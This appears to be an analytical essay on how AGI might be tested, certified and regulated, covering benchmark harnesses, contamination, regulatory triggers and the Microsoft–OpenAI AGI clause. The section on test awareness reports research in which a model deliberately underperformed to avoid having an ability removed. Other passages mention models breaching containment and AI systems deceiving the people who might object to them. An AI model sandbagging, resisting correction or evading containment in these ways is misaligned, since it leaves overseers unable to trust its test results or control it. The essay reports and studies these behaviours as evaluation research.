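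The dispute began before Astra's release. In July 2026, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which surprised its developers because it had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, and eventually lost access to its early moves.

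OpenAI's engineers changed two settings. They let the model keep its reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages they used compaction, in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

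When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that it had not released publicly. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's two settings, and the Standard harness did not. ARC Prize published the score and cost for every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
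| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did far better in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the first at maximum effort. Keeping track of the game seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses.

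The best argument for the lower figure, Astra's 62.7%, is that every company's model faces the same conditions. ARC Prize wants to compare models, and it would learn little if each company used its own harness. Only the 62.7% score, not the 99.9%, can be compared directly with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had set 99.9% beside 7.8% without explaining the difference. The minimal harness also provides all the information needed to solve each game, and a sufficiently intelligent player could learn to write better notes.

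OpenAI can reply that the higher figure describes the product people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Other developers can use the same settings. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A chess player who forgot her plan after every move would play badly even if she were able to plan.

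The 99.9% score seems the better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, but the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other models. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the AGI claims, similarly treats both scores as real but describes the lower one as closer to a measure of the single model and the higher one as a measure of an optimised system.

#### Adding tools

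More elaborate harnesses make the boundary harder to draw. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes one that saves a record of the whole game to a file and lets the model write programs to search it. In one game, an agent wrote a program that replayed every past move to check whether its theory of the rules predicted the results. The harness scored within 2 to 4 points of the best earlier harnesses while using less than a quarter of the tokens.

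ARC Prize also tried Astra in this harness. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict where the guards would go. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, and does not compare them with human testers' scores because those testers could not write programs.

A good harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, can apparently raise a weaker model's score a lot. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for an agent using Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 programs over 25 games. The same Anthropic model got 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test. Strands makes the harness and announced the result itself, and it appears to have used the easier public games. The harness probably helped, but the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much.

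Burnell and colleagues have a practical reason for testing the whole system. Companies often don't disclose how its parts work, and it may not be possible to separate them. They admit that, oddly, this approach means the same model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

A certifier can accept that oddity if the certificate describes exactly what passed. It should name the model version, effort setting, harness, tools, memory and spending limit. A model name alone, such as "GPT-6 Astra", would be too vague. The right system to test also depends on the purpose. A buyer wants to know about the product on sale, while an official worried about misuse needs to know what the model can do in the best harness anyone is likely to build.

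The certificate should also specify which run counts. The Next Web reports that the draft launch announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published version used a higher score from a lower effort setting. Fortune found that OpenAI changed five other figures after publication, including Astra's rate of invented answers, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back again.

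Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because the model, harness and marking are all still changing. He may well be right, but a certifier could not accept that explanation from a candidate, who should submit a finished system.

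### Has the model seen the questions?

Contamination occurs when test questions or close copies get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it appears to have worked out. Keeping the questions secret prevents the simplest kind of contamination, but a developer can still train a model on a very large number of similar questions.

ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two generations of its benchmark, by accident or on purpose. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this process can produce millions of puzzles. If the benchmark's secret puzzles are similar enough to these, little in them will be new to the model.

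The evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material, though it doesn't show how much that material raised its score. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that secret questions now also need to differ in kind from the public examples.

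One of Majumdar's theorems gives a way to think about this. If an agent has practised on n tasks, the expected gap between its score on those tasks and its score on fresh ones is at most

√(2I/n)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and I is the amount of information about those particular tasks that the agent has retained. If n is 1,000 and I is 5, the gap is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. An agent that had memorised many of the answers could have an I of 500 or more, at which point the formula allows any gap at all. Majumdar takes the theorem as a warning about agents that retain little, but it implies the opposite. Those are the agents whose practice scores an examiner can trust most.

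Matej Šprogar, a computer scientist at the University of Maribor, publishes his tests instead of hiding them. His *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes twelve requirements and a test for each. The system receives a stream of meaningless ten-bit signals and has to learn to predict what comes next. There are too many possible streams to memorise, but a programmer who has read the tests could still build a system just to pass them. A pass is therefore meaningful only if the system's developers did not know the tests. Šprogar reports that no system developed without that knowledge has passed.

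He considers failure much more informative, because a system that breaks any one requirement cannot be an AGI. That holds only if all twelve requirements are necessary, which he presents as a hypothesis. One of them, that a system must start without any knowledge of its environment, would exclude an already trained model, however capable it was.

### Does the model know it is a test?

Failure is evidence that a system lacks an ability only if the system was trying and the harness allowed it to succeed. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, but changing two settings nearly tripled its score, so an examiner would have been wrong to treat 13.3% as the limit of the model's ability. A system might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

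A model can adjust its behaviour for a test only if it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use, and asked which was which. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Google has since replaced that model, and it would be unwise to assume that its successors are worse at this.

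Models have also underperformed when given a reason to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document suggesting that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. Its accuracy dropped from 99% to 34%. The researchers designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows that a model can deliberately underperform but does not measure how often one would do so in an ordinary examination.

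This weakens the rule of three, and adding more questions cannot fix the problem. Three thousand tasks without a failure put a limit on how often a system fails during tests. If the system behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it, the examiner has sampled the wrong population. The best remedies are to make test tasks look like real work, include some real work, and check whether results change when the system has a reason to do well or badly. Examiners can also read the model's written reasoning, although this is less reassuring given OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

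### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Two very demanding tests reached that point in 2026:

| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
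| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% (Standard harness), 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

The launch score for FrontierMath Tier 4 in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) was on the original 50 problems. Astra's 97.6% was on the corrected set of 43, so the corrections could explain part of the rise. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved. The tier took 14 months to saturate. ARC-AGI-3 took less than six months in the Provider Adapter harness, though there is still room for improvement in the Standard harness. By contrast, ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and the winner of the 2024 competition still scored only 53.5%.

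A pass mark can still be useful after many systems reach it, if the test measures what an AGI must be able to do. But rapid saturation should make a certifier suspicious, because developers may have found a narrower way to do well instead of making their systems much more general. Astra scored far lower on office work than in mathematics, which suggests that a near-perfect score on one test can leave a lot unmeasured.

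Replacing a worn-out test creates another problem because it changes what the scores mean. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests into one index, revised the index the day after Astra's launch. It removed GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions, because the best models had saturated it. It also added harder tasks and gave more weight to secret ones. According to The Next Web, Astra had scored 61 on the earlier index. After another revision on 7 September, Artificial Analysis put Astra at 53. If a law or contract had required a score of 60, Astra would have qualified on Thursday but not the following Monday, although the model had not become any less capable.

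### When should a certificate expire?

A certificate for an AI system can go out of date quickly because companies constantly replace or alter their systems, whereas a person who passes an exam is much the same a month later. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, two weeks after its previous top model. If certifying that previous model had taken three months, it would no longer have been Google's top model when the certificate was issued.

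The simplest rule is that a certificate covers only the version tested and lapses when the developer changes the system. Changes to the harness and its settings should count, since OpenAI tripled a score without changing the model. But applied strictly, the rule would cancel a certificate even when an engineer corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. A certifier could let the developer report small changes and rerun part of the test, but require a full examination after new training or new tools.

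A partial retest of 300 fresh tasks without a failure would put the failure rate below 1%, which is not enough to confirm an earlier result of 1 in 1,000. If a developer released a new version every two weeks, repeating the full test each time would take 26 examinations of 3,000 tasks a year, or 78,000 tasks without a failure. The certifier could use fewer tasks by assuming that the new version was much like the old one, but the retest is meant to check that assumption.

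Certificates also need an expiry date for systems that don't change. Customers find new uses for a system, so the test gradually stops resembling their work, which is a slow form of Majumdar's distribution shift. A refusal to certify can also go out of date, because someone may build a better harness for the same model. Other industries also monitor products after approval. For AI, a fixed term of perhaps six months would be reasonable at the current pace, with an earlier retest if serious failures came to light. Each retest would have to include Reynolds's checks on whether abilities last, since an update could damage a system's memory without affecting its mathematics.

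When a certifier tests a model on the developer's computers, the developer receives the questions and could keep them, so they are no longer secret. The certifier therefore needs a large bank of questions. It should draw a random selection for each examination and retire those questions afterwards. It could also run the test on computers that the developer cannot inspect, if the developer is willing to hand over the model.

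New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. Examination boards deal with this by repeating a few questions from one sitting to the next. If candidates do as well as earlier candidates on the repeated questions but worse on the new ones, the new ones are probably harder, and the board can adjust the pass mark. For AI systems, the repeated questions are the most likely to have leaked, and a system that had memorised them would make the rest of the paper look harder than it is. The certifier would then lower the pass mark for a candidate that had seen some of the answers. Testing each new set of questions on a new group of people avoids this, because their results don't depend on what a model has memorised, but the certifier has to pay for human tests every time.

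## What should a certificate trigger?

A certifier can mistakenly certify a system that isn't AGI, which is a false alarm, or refuse one that is, which is a miss. Raising the pass mark prevents some false alarms but causes more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To choose a pass mark, the certifier has to know which mistake does more harm, and that depends on what the certificate triggers.

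### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the examiners have finished their tests and put the probability that a system is AGI at p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. If the government acts, it loses F only when the system turns out not to be AGI, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

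p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The government has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing real AGI. It should act once the probability of AGI exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. Doctors reason similarly when they start treatment before a firm diagnosis.

When a certificate triggers a safety inspection, a needless inspection wastes a few weeks of work, while a missed one could leave the public exposed to a powerful system that nobody has checked. If a missed inspection is nine times as bad as a needless one, the agency should certify once the probability that the system is AGI reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. When a certificate triggers only a public announcement, a false announcement could send investors' money to the wrong company and discredit the agency, but an agency that waits can still make the announcement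 next month. If a false announcement is four times as bad as a late one, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A system with a 50% chance of being AGI should therefore get the inspection but not the announcement.

Examiners have to convert a test score into a probability that the candidate is AGI. Imagine 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 are AGI. If the test passes 90% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900, it passes 90 of each, so a candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being AGI. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise that to 90%, which is enough for the announcement. But two tests of AI systems are rarely independent. For example, if a system can't remember what happened last week, neither of two written exams would reveal it.

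The decision also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who believed that only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were AGI would put the chance at about 8% after one pass, and would not even order the inspection. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could accept the same test results and costs and still reach opposite decisions because their starting estimates differ.

The harm from each kind of error is harder to agree on than the arithmetic. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, while a miss may hurt everybody else, so each side has a reason to exaggerate its own loss. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold drops from 10% to 1%. For someone who thinks a miss could end in human extinction, the threshold drops almost to zero, and the government would have to act against nearly every new model. A sensible response is to start with measures that do little harm if they prove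 unnecessary, and to save the more disruptive ones for stronger evidence.

OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra before formally rating the model Critical. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company could not rule out a Critical rating and had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI formally gave Astra the rating more than three weeks later.

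### Who wants to pass?

Developers overclaim when a pass brings money or prestige. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that the heads of AI companies have loudly promised AGI within a few years, and that some of their companies' value may rest on those promises. A company can attract customers and staff by declaring a near-future system AGI, and risks a collapse in its share price if it never does. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also criticizes companies for constantly asserting that AGI is close, which it says tilts many debates about how AI affects society.

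If a pass brings duties, developers will understate what their systems can do, and they can do so in ways that look less suspicious than making a model underperform in tests. A company could sell an agent as an "assistant" and require users to click a button before each action, though most would soon click without reading. It could also stop training just below a legal limit on computing. As Aguilera Briones notes, whoever defines AGI can trigger or delay regulation, so a company may favor a generous definition in its advertising and a strict one in its evidence to a legislature.

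If a single certificate brought both prestige and duties, a company's finances would affect whether it sought certification. If the duties cost $20 million a year, a large company that expected the certificate to bring in $500 million of extra profit would apply, while a start-up that expected $5 million would try to fail, even if their models were identical.

Separate certificates would solve part of this problem. A developer that wants a title should have to apply and prove its case, and the certifier should count the lower end of the range of results. For a finding that brings duties, the certifier should count the best result that any competent tester can get from the system, and should be able to open a case without an application. The European Commission already has a similar power under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It can place a model in the most heavily regulated group on its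 own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

### The case for a general trigger

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) argues for making general intelligence itself a legal trigger. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks with little human oversight. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope and can handle or learn tasks it was not trained for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best, though a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks.

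The argument is that the danger comes from combining the three properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better at its job than any person, but it has no other skills it could use to cause trouble. If a broad system waits for a person to approve each step, that person has a chance to stop it. A system with all three properties can make a long plan, deceive the people who might object, and carry the plan out. Its developer can also run many copies of it at once.

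The institute therefore proposes counting how many of the three properties a system has and setting a separate limit on computing. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform in training.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audit by national authorities |
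| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that people can control the system, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

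The ban in Tier 4 would last until countries agreed to lift it. In February 2025 the institute placed OpenAI's o3 model in Tier 2 because it judged the model to be general and intelligent but not autonomous. GPT-6 Astra, which can operate a computer through long tasks, would probably be in Tier 3.

A general trigger could also catch dangers that nobody has listed. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, apparently because of a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. A regulator that watched only programs built for hacking would have missed it. The article compares such a model to a powerful jet engine, which can be used in civilian or military aircraft, so the model may be risky before anyone knows how it will be used.

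### The case for dropping the label

Kapoor and Narayanan think a declaration of AGI gives a government nothing to act on. They say the atomic bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. AGI has no such obvious moment of arrival, and they expect its economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because businesses have to reorganise before they can make much use of a new technology.

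Some researchers argue that the fear of losing control of AI confuses capability with power. A system's capability is what it can do when given a task, and its power depends on what people give it access to. A model that could design an excellent drug trial cannot run one unless a hospital provides patients. They think people can keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and that regulation can reinforce the commercial reasons for doing so.

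Under the error-cost rule, Kapoor and Narayanan could agree with the Future of Life Institute on every test result and still disagree completely about what to do. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, failing to notice that a system has become AGI does almost no harm, so M is close to zero and the threshold for action is close to 100%. The Future of Life Institute believes that AGI could escape human control and even cause extinction, which would make M enormous and push the threshold towards zero.

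Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the label for other reasons. Their subject is research goals, but two of their complaints also apply to legislation. They argue first that a familiar word creates an illusion of consensus. Legislators could all vote for a law about AGI while each had a different machine in mind, and the disagreement would emerge only in court. They also object to "generality", for which they list eight meanings in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs and its ability to cope with unfamiliar data. They cite an argument that engineers can hardly test a product under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every environment. A regulator of a particular use, such as screening job applicants, at least knows what conditions to test.

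### How each side replies

Supporters of a general trigger can argue that the distinction between capability and power is weaker than it sounds, because companies sell agents for their ability to work unsupervised. Some systems have also gone beyond the access their developers meant to give them. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models breached containment. These breaches are awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who rely on people to control the environment in which a system works. They could fairly reply that lawmakers can require better containment without asking whether the system that escaped was AGI.

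Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI might learn to improve itself without limit, and they want early-warning systems for that. But they don't think AGI is the right warning sign, since a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject the compromise of keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better. They think the term has so much cultural significance that even a careful definition would feed the hype. They do accept that DeepMind's levels could help if society tied each level to specific risks, as it can with levels of driving automation.

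Astra is a strong example in favor of dropping the AGI label. It doesn't clearly meet any of the leading standards for AGI, yet OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity. A law triggered only by a finding of AGI would have applied too late. The institute's tiers have a similar gap. A narrow program that was very good at designing poisons would be strong only in intelligence, so it would fall into Tier 1 with self-driving cars, and its developer would have no duties during training.

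Tier 3 has the opposite problem, because its requirements may be impossible to meet. Nobody has produced a mathematical proof that people can control a large language model. The institute hopes that AI systems will soon write programs that are simple enough to verify and can replace the neural network. Until that happens, the tier would amount to a ban, so a false alarm would have very serious consequences.

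The better case is for tying different duties to different evidence. Heavy duties, such as withholding a model from the public, should follow from evidence of a particular dangerous capability. Breadth and autonomy are good reasons for lighter duties, such as notifying a regulator and accepting an inspection, because a broad, autonomous model is more likely to pose unlisted dangers. Officials could apply such a trigger without deciding whether a machine had reached human level.

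### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union already has roughly this arrangement, although its law does not require anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is a much lower standard than matching an educated adult. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

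More demanding duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These include testing the model for dangerous behaviour, reducing the risks, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter this group. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

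A developer can estimate its training compute from its hardware or from the model's parameters (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. If 10,000 chips could each perform 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40% of that for 30 days, the total would be about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit. A common rule of thumb for the parameter-based method is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would come to 1.2 × 10^25.

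Compute works well as a trigger because a model can't lower the figure by doing badly on purpose. The developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Article 52 of the Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. Erben and colleagues propose notification when a developer commits the resources for training, though they want more clarity on how certain the developer has to be.

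Compute's weakness is that it measures effort instead of ability. Better training methods let later models do more with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss an efficient and dangerous model. Cheaper computing, meanwhile, brings many unremarkable models over the threshold. A compute threshold also misses any ability a model gains from a better harness.

Developers can also understate the figure. To detect this, Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly. The Act lets the Commission change it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and national governments had urged the Commission to do so, but it had not committed to a change. He called the threshold outdated and wrote that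 tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. The threshold is unchanged in the July text.

Other studies for the Commission suggest adding criteria. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because a bias that does little harm in a rarely used model could affect millions of people in a popular one. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend saving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or will work in high-risk areas.

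The Commission can now enforce these rules. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

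The Act's duties based on generality and compute already apply, but critics who want Europe to regulate particular uses instead of models will have to wait for the part that covers uses. That part includes systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and Legal 500 reports that most of its requirements will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will follow on 2 August 2028.

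New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law is aimed at large companies that train the most advanced models and, like the EU's, uses computing power to identify them. The federal government could still challenge it. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to contest state AI laws that the administration considers unlawful or harmful to innovation. The order cannot repeal New York's law, but a court could block the law.

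Developers' own capability thresholds, such as the one behind Astra's Critical rating, are the most specific triggers and the easiest to change. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners, partly to give defenders time to adapt. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can change its own thresholds when they become a burden, which is a good reason to put the most important ones into law.

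### Registration as a lighter alternative

A duty to register is cheap and avoids most of the difficulties of certification. Suppose an entry costs a company €10,000, and a missing entry for a system that turns out to be dangerous costs the public €1 million on average. Under the error-cost rule, a system should then be registered once the probability that it is dangerous reaches about 1%. With a threshold that low, it makes sense to register every large model and leave the argument about AGI for later.

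A useful register entry would name the developer and a person officials could reach in an emergency. It would identify the model version, the compute used to train it, the release date, and the tools and memory the developer supplies with it. It would also list the tests the model had taken, who ran them, any certificate issued or refused, and any serious incidents. The developer would have to update the entry when it changed the system, because an out-of-date register could mislead people more than having no register.

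Customers and journalists need the name of the developer, the version and the test results. Regulators also need to know where the developer stores the model and which weaknesses it has not yet fixed, but those details should not be public because they would help thieves and hackers. The EU's AI Act makes a similar compromise by requiring the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

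The register can't show that a system is safe, or even that it works. A company may still put "registered with the European Commission" on its website and let customers assume otherwise, so each public entry should state that registration is not approval. The register also can't show what is missing from it. A developer that hides a training run won't register it, which is why Erben and colleagues focus so much on undeclared runs. Models that anyone can download are also hard to track, because the original developer may not know who has modified a copy or what it now does.

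### The robots of 2017

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an EU-wide registration system for advanced robots, perhaps under a new European agency. The request was part of a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions.

The Parliament mainly wanted to settle who pays when a robot causes damage. It suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with a registration number linking each robot to its fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the number to learn how much money was available and who had contributed. This is a good model for a register because it is designed around what an injured person would want to know.

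The Parliament's definition of a smart robot, which included autonomy, adapting to its surroundings and at least minor physical support, has held up less well. Members were thinking of machines such as care robots, drones and self-driving cars. A language model that runs in a data centre and has no body would fit the definition awkwardly at best, though such models have since become the main subject of the debate. A register limited to current kinds of machine will probably exclude later ones.

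The resolution is better known for asking the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. A company is already a legal person in this sense, since it can own property and be sued, although nobody thinks it has a mind. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do and worried that manufacturers would escape liability. A robot can pay damages only from money that somebody has given it, so a manufacturer could give it a small sum and leave victims to claim against that. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

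A certificate of AGI could revive the idea of making machines legally responsible, because a developer facing a lawsuit might argue that a machine certified as intelligent should answer for its own mistakes. The certificate would be poor support for that argument, because general intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for taking on legal obligations. A ten-year-old has it but can't sign a mortgage, while a company with no employees can. To make machines legally responsible, legislators would have to decide who would fund them and who would pay when the money ran out, and they couldn't settle either question by testing a machine's ability.

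## What happened when a contract depended on an AGI verdict?

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In that time the two companies changed the definition of AGI, who would decide whether OpenAI had built it, and what would happen if it had. They dropped the condition in April 2026, and there is no public record of anyone ruling on whether it had been met.

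### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' public wording from then on. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's board was to decide whether that had happened.

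The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's Charter uses nearly the same wording and leaves the same gaps for an examiner to fill, but it refers to "systems" in the plural. With billions of dollars at stake, that difference could have led to a long legal dispute. On a strict reading of the contract, a legal program, an accounting program and a coding program that together outperformed people at most paid work would not count as AGI, because no single program did.

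A declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology and sell or withhold it as it liked. It would also have angered Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and computers and would have lost access just when the technology was worth most. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by the time of the trial, according to Quartz (2026), and a Microsoft manager testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship. If The Decoder is right about the board, Microsoft had also let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights would end.

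### AGI as a sum of money

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion figure seems to have come from limits on what investors could earn. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous dossier that cites a court order, lists Microsoft's maximum returns as $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion and $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. These add up to $92 billion, so most of the $100 billion may have been Microsoft's own returns.

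On this reading, the definition is more reasonable than it sounds, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine joked, in a passage Willison quotes, about OpenAI building a superintelligence, writing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". The profit definition was presumably meant to ensure that OpenAI would have the money to pay them. According to the dossier, the $60 billion limit was also due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. If the definition followed the limits, the pass mark for AGI would have risen by $12 billion in the first year for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

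The profit test is a very poor measure of intelligence. A program that could only design excellent medicines might earn $100 billion, while a generally intelligent system given away for free would earn nothing. The reported wording also sets no deadline. A system that made $5 billion a year would reach the total in twenty years, so whether it has the "ability" depends on how much time is allowed. The phrase "only when" leaves open whether the profit test replaced the 2019 definition or was added to it.

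OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating over the AGI clause before anyone claimed its terms had been met. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the clause removed, and that OpenAI refused to remove it.

### The expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI compromised on 28 October 2025, after what Fortune described as nearly a year of negotiation. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that it would still declare AGI itself, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

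The new terms made an AGI verdict much less damaging to Microsoft, which would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if some of those models were AGI. A verdict would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to end in 2030 anyway.

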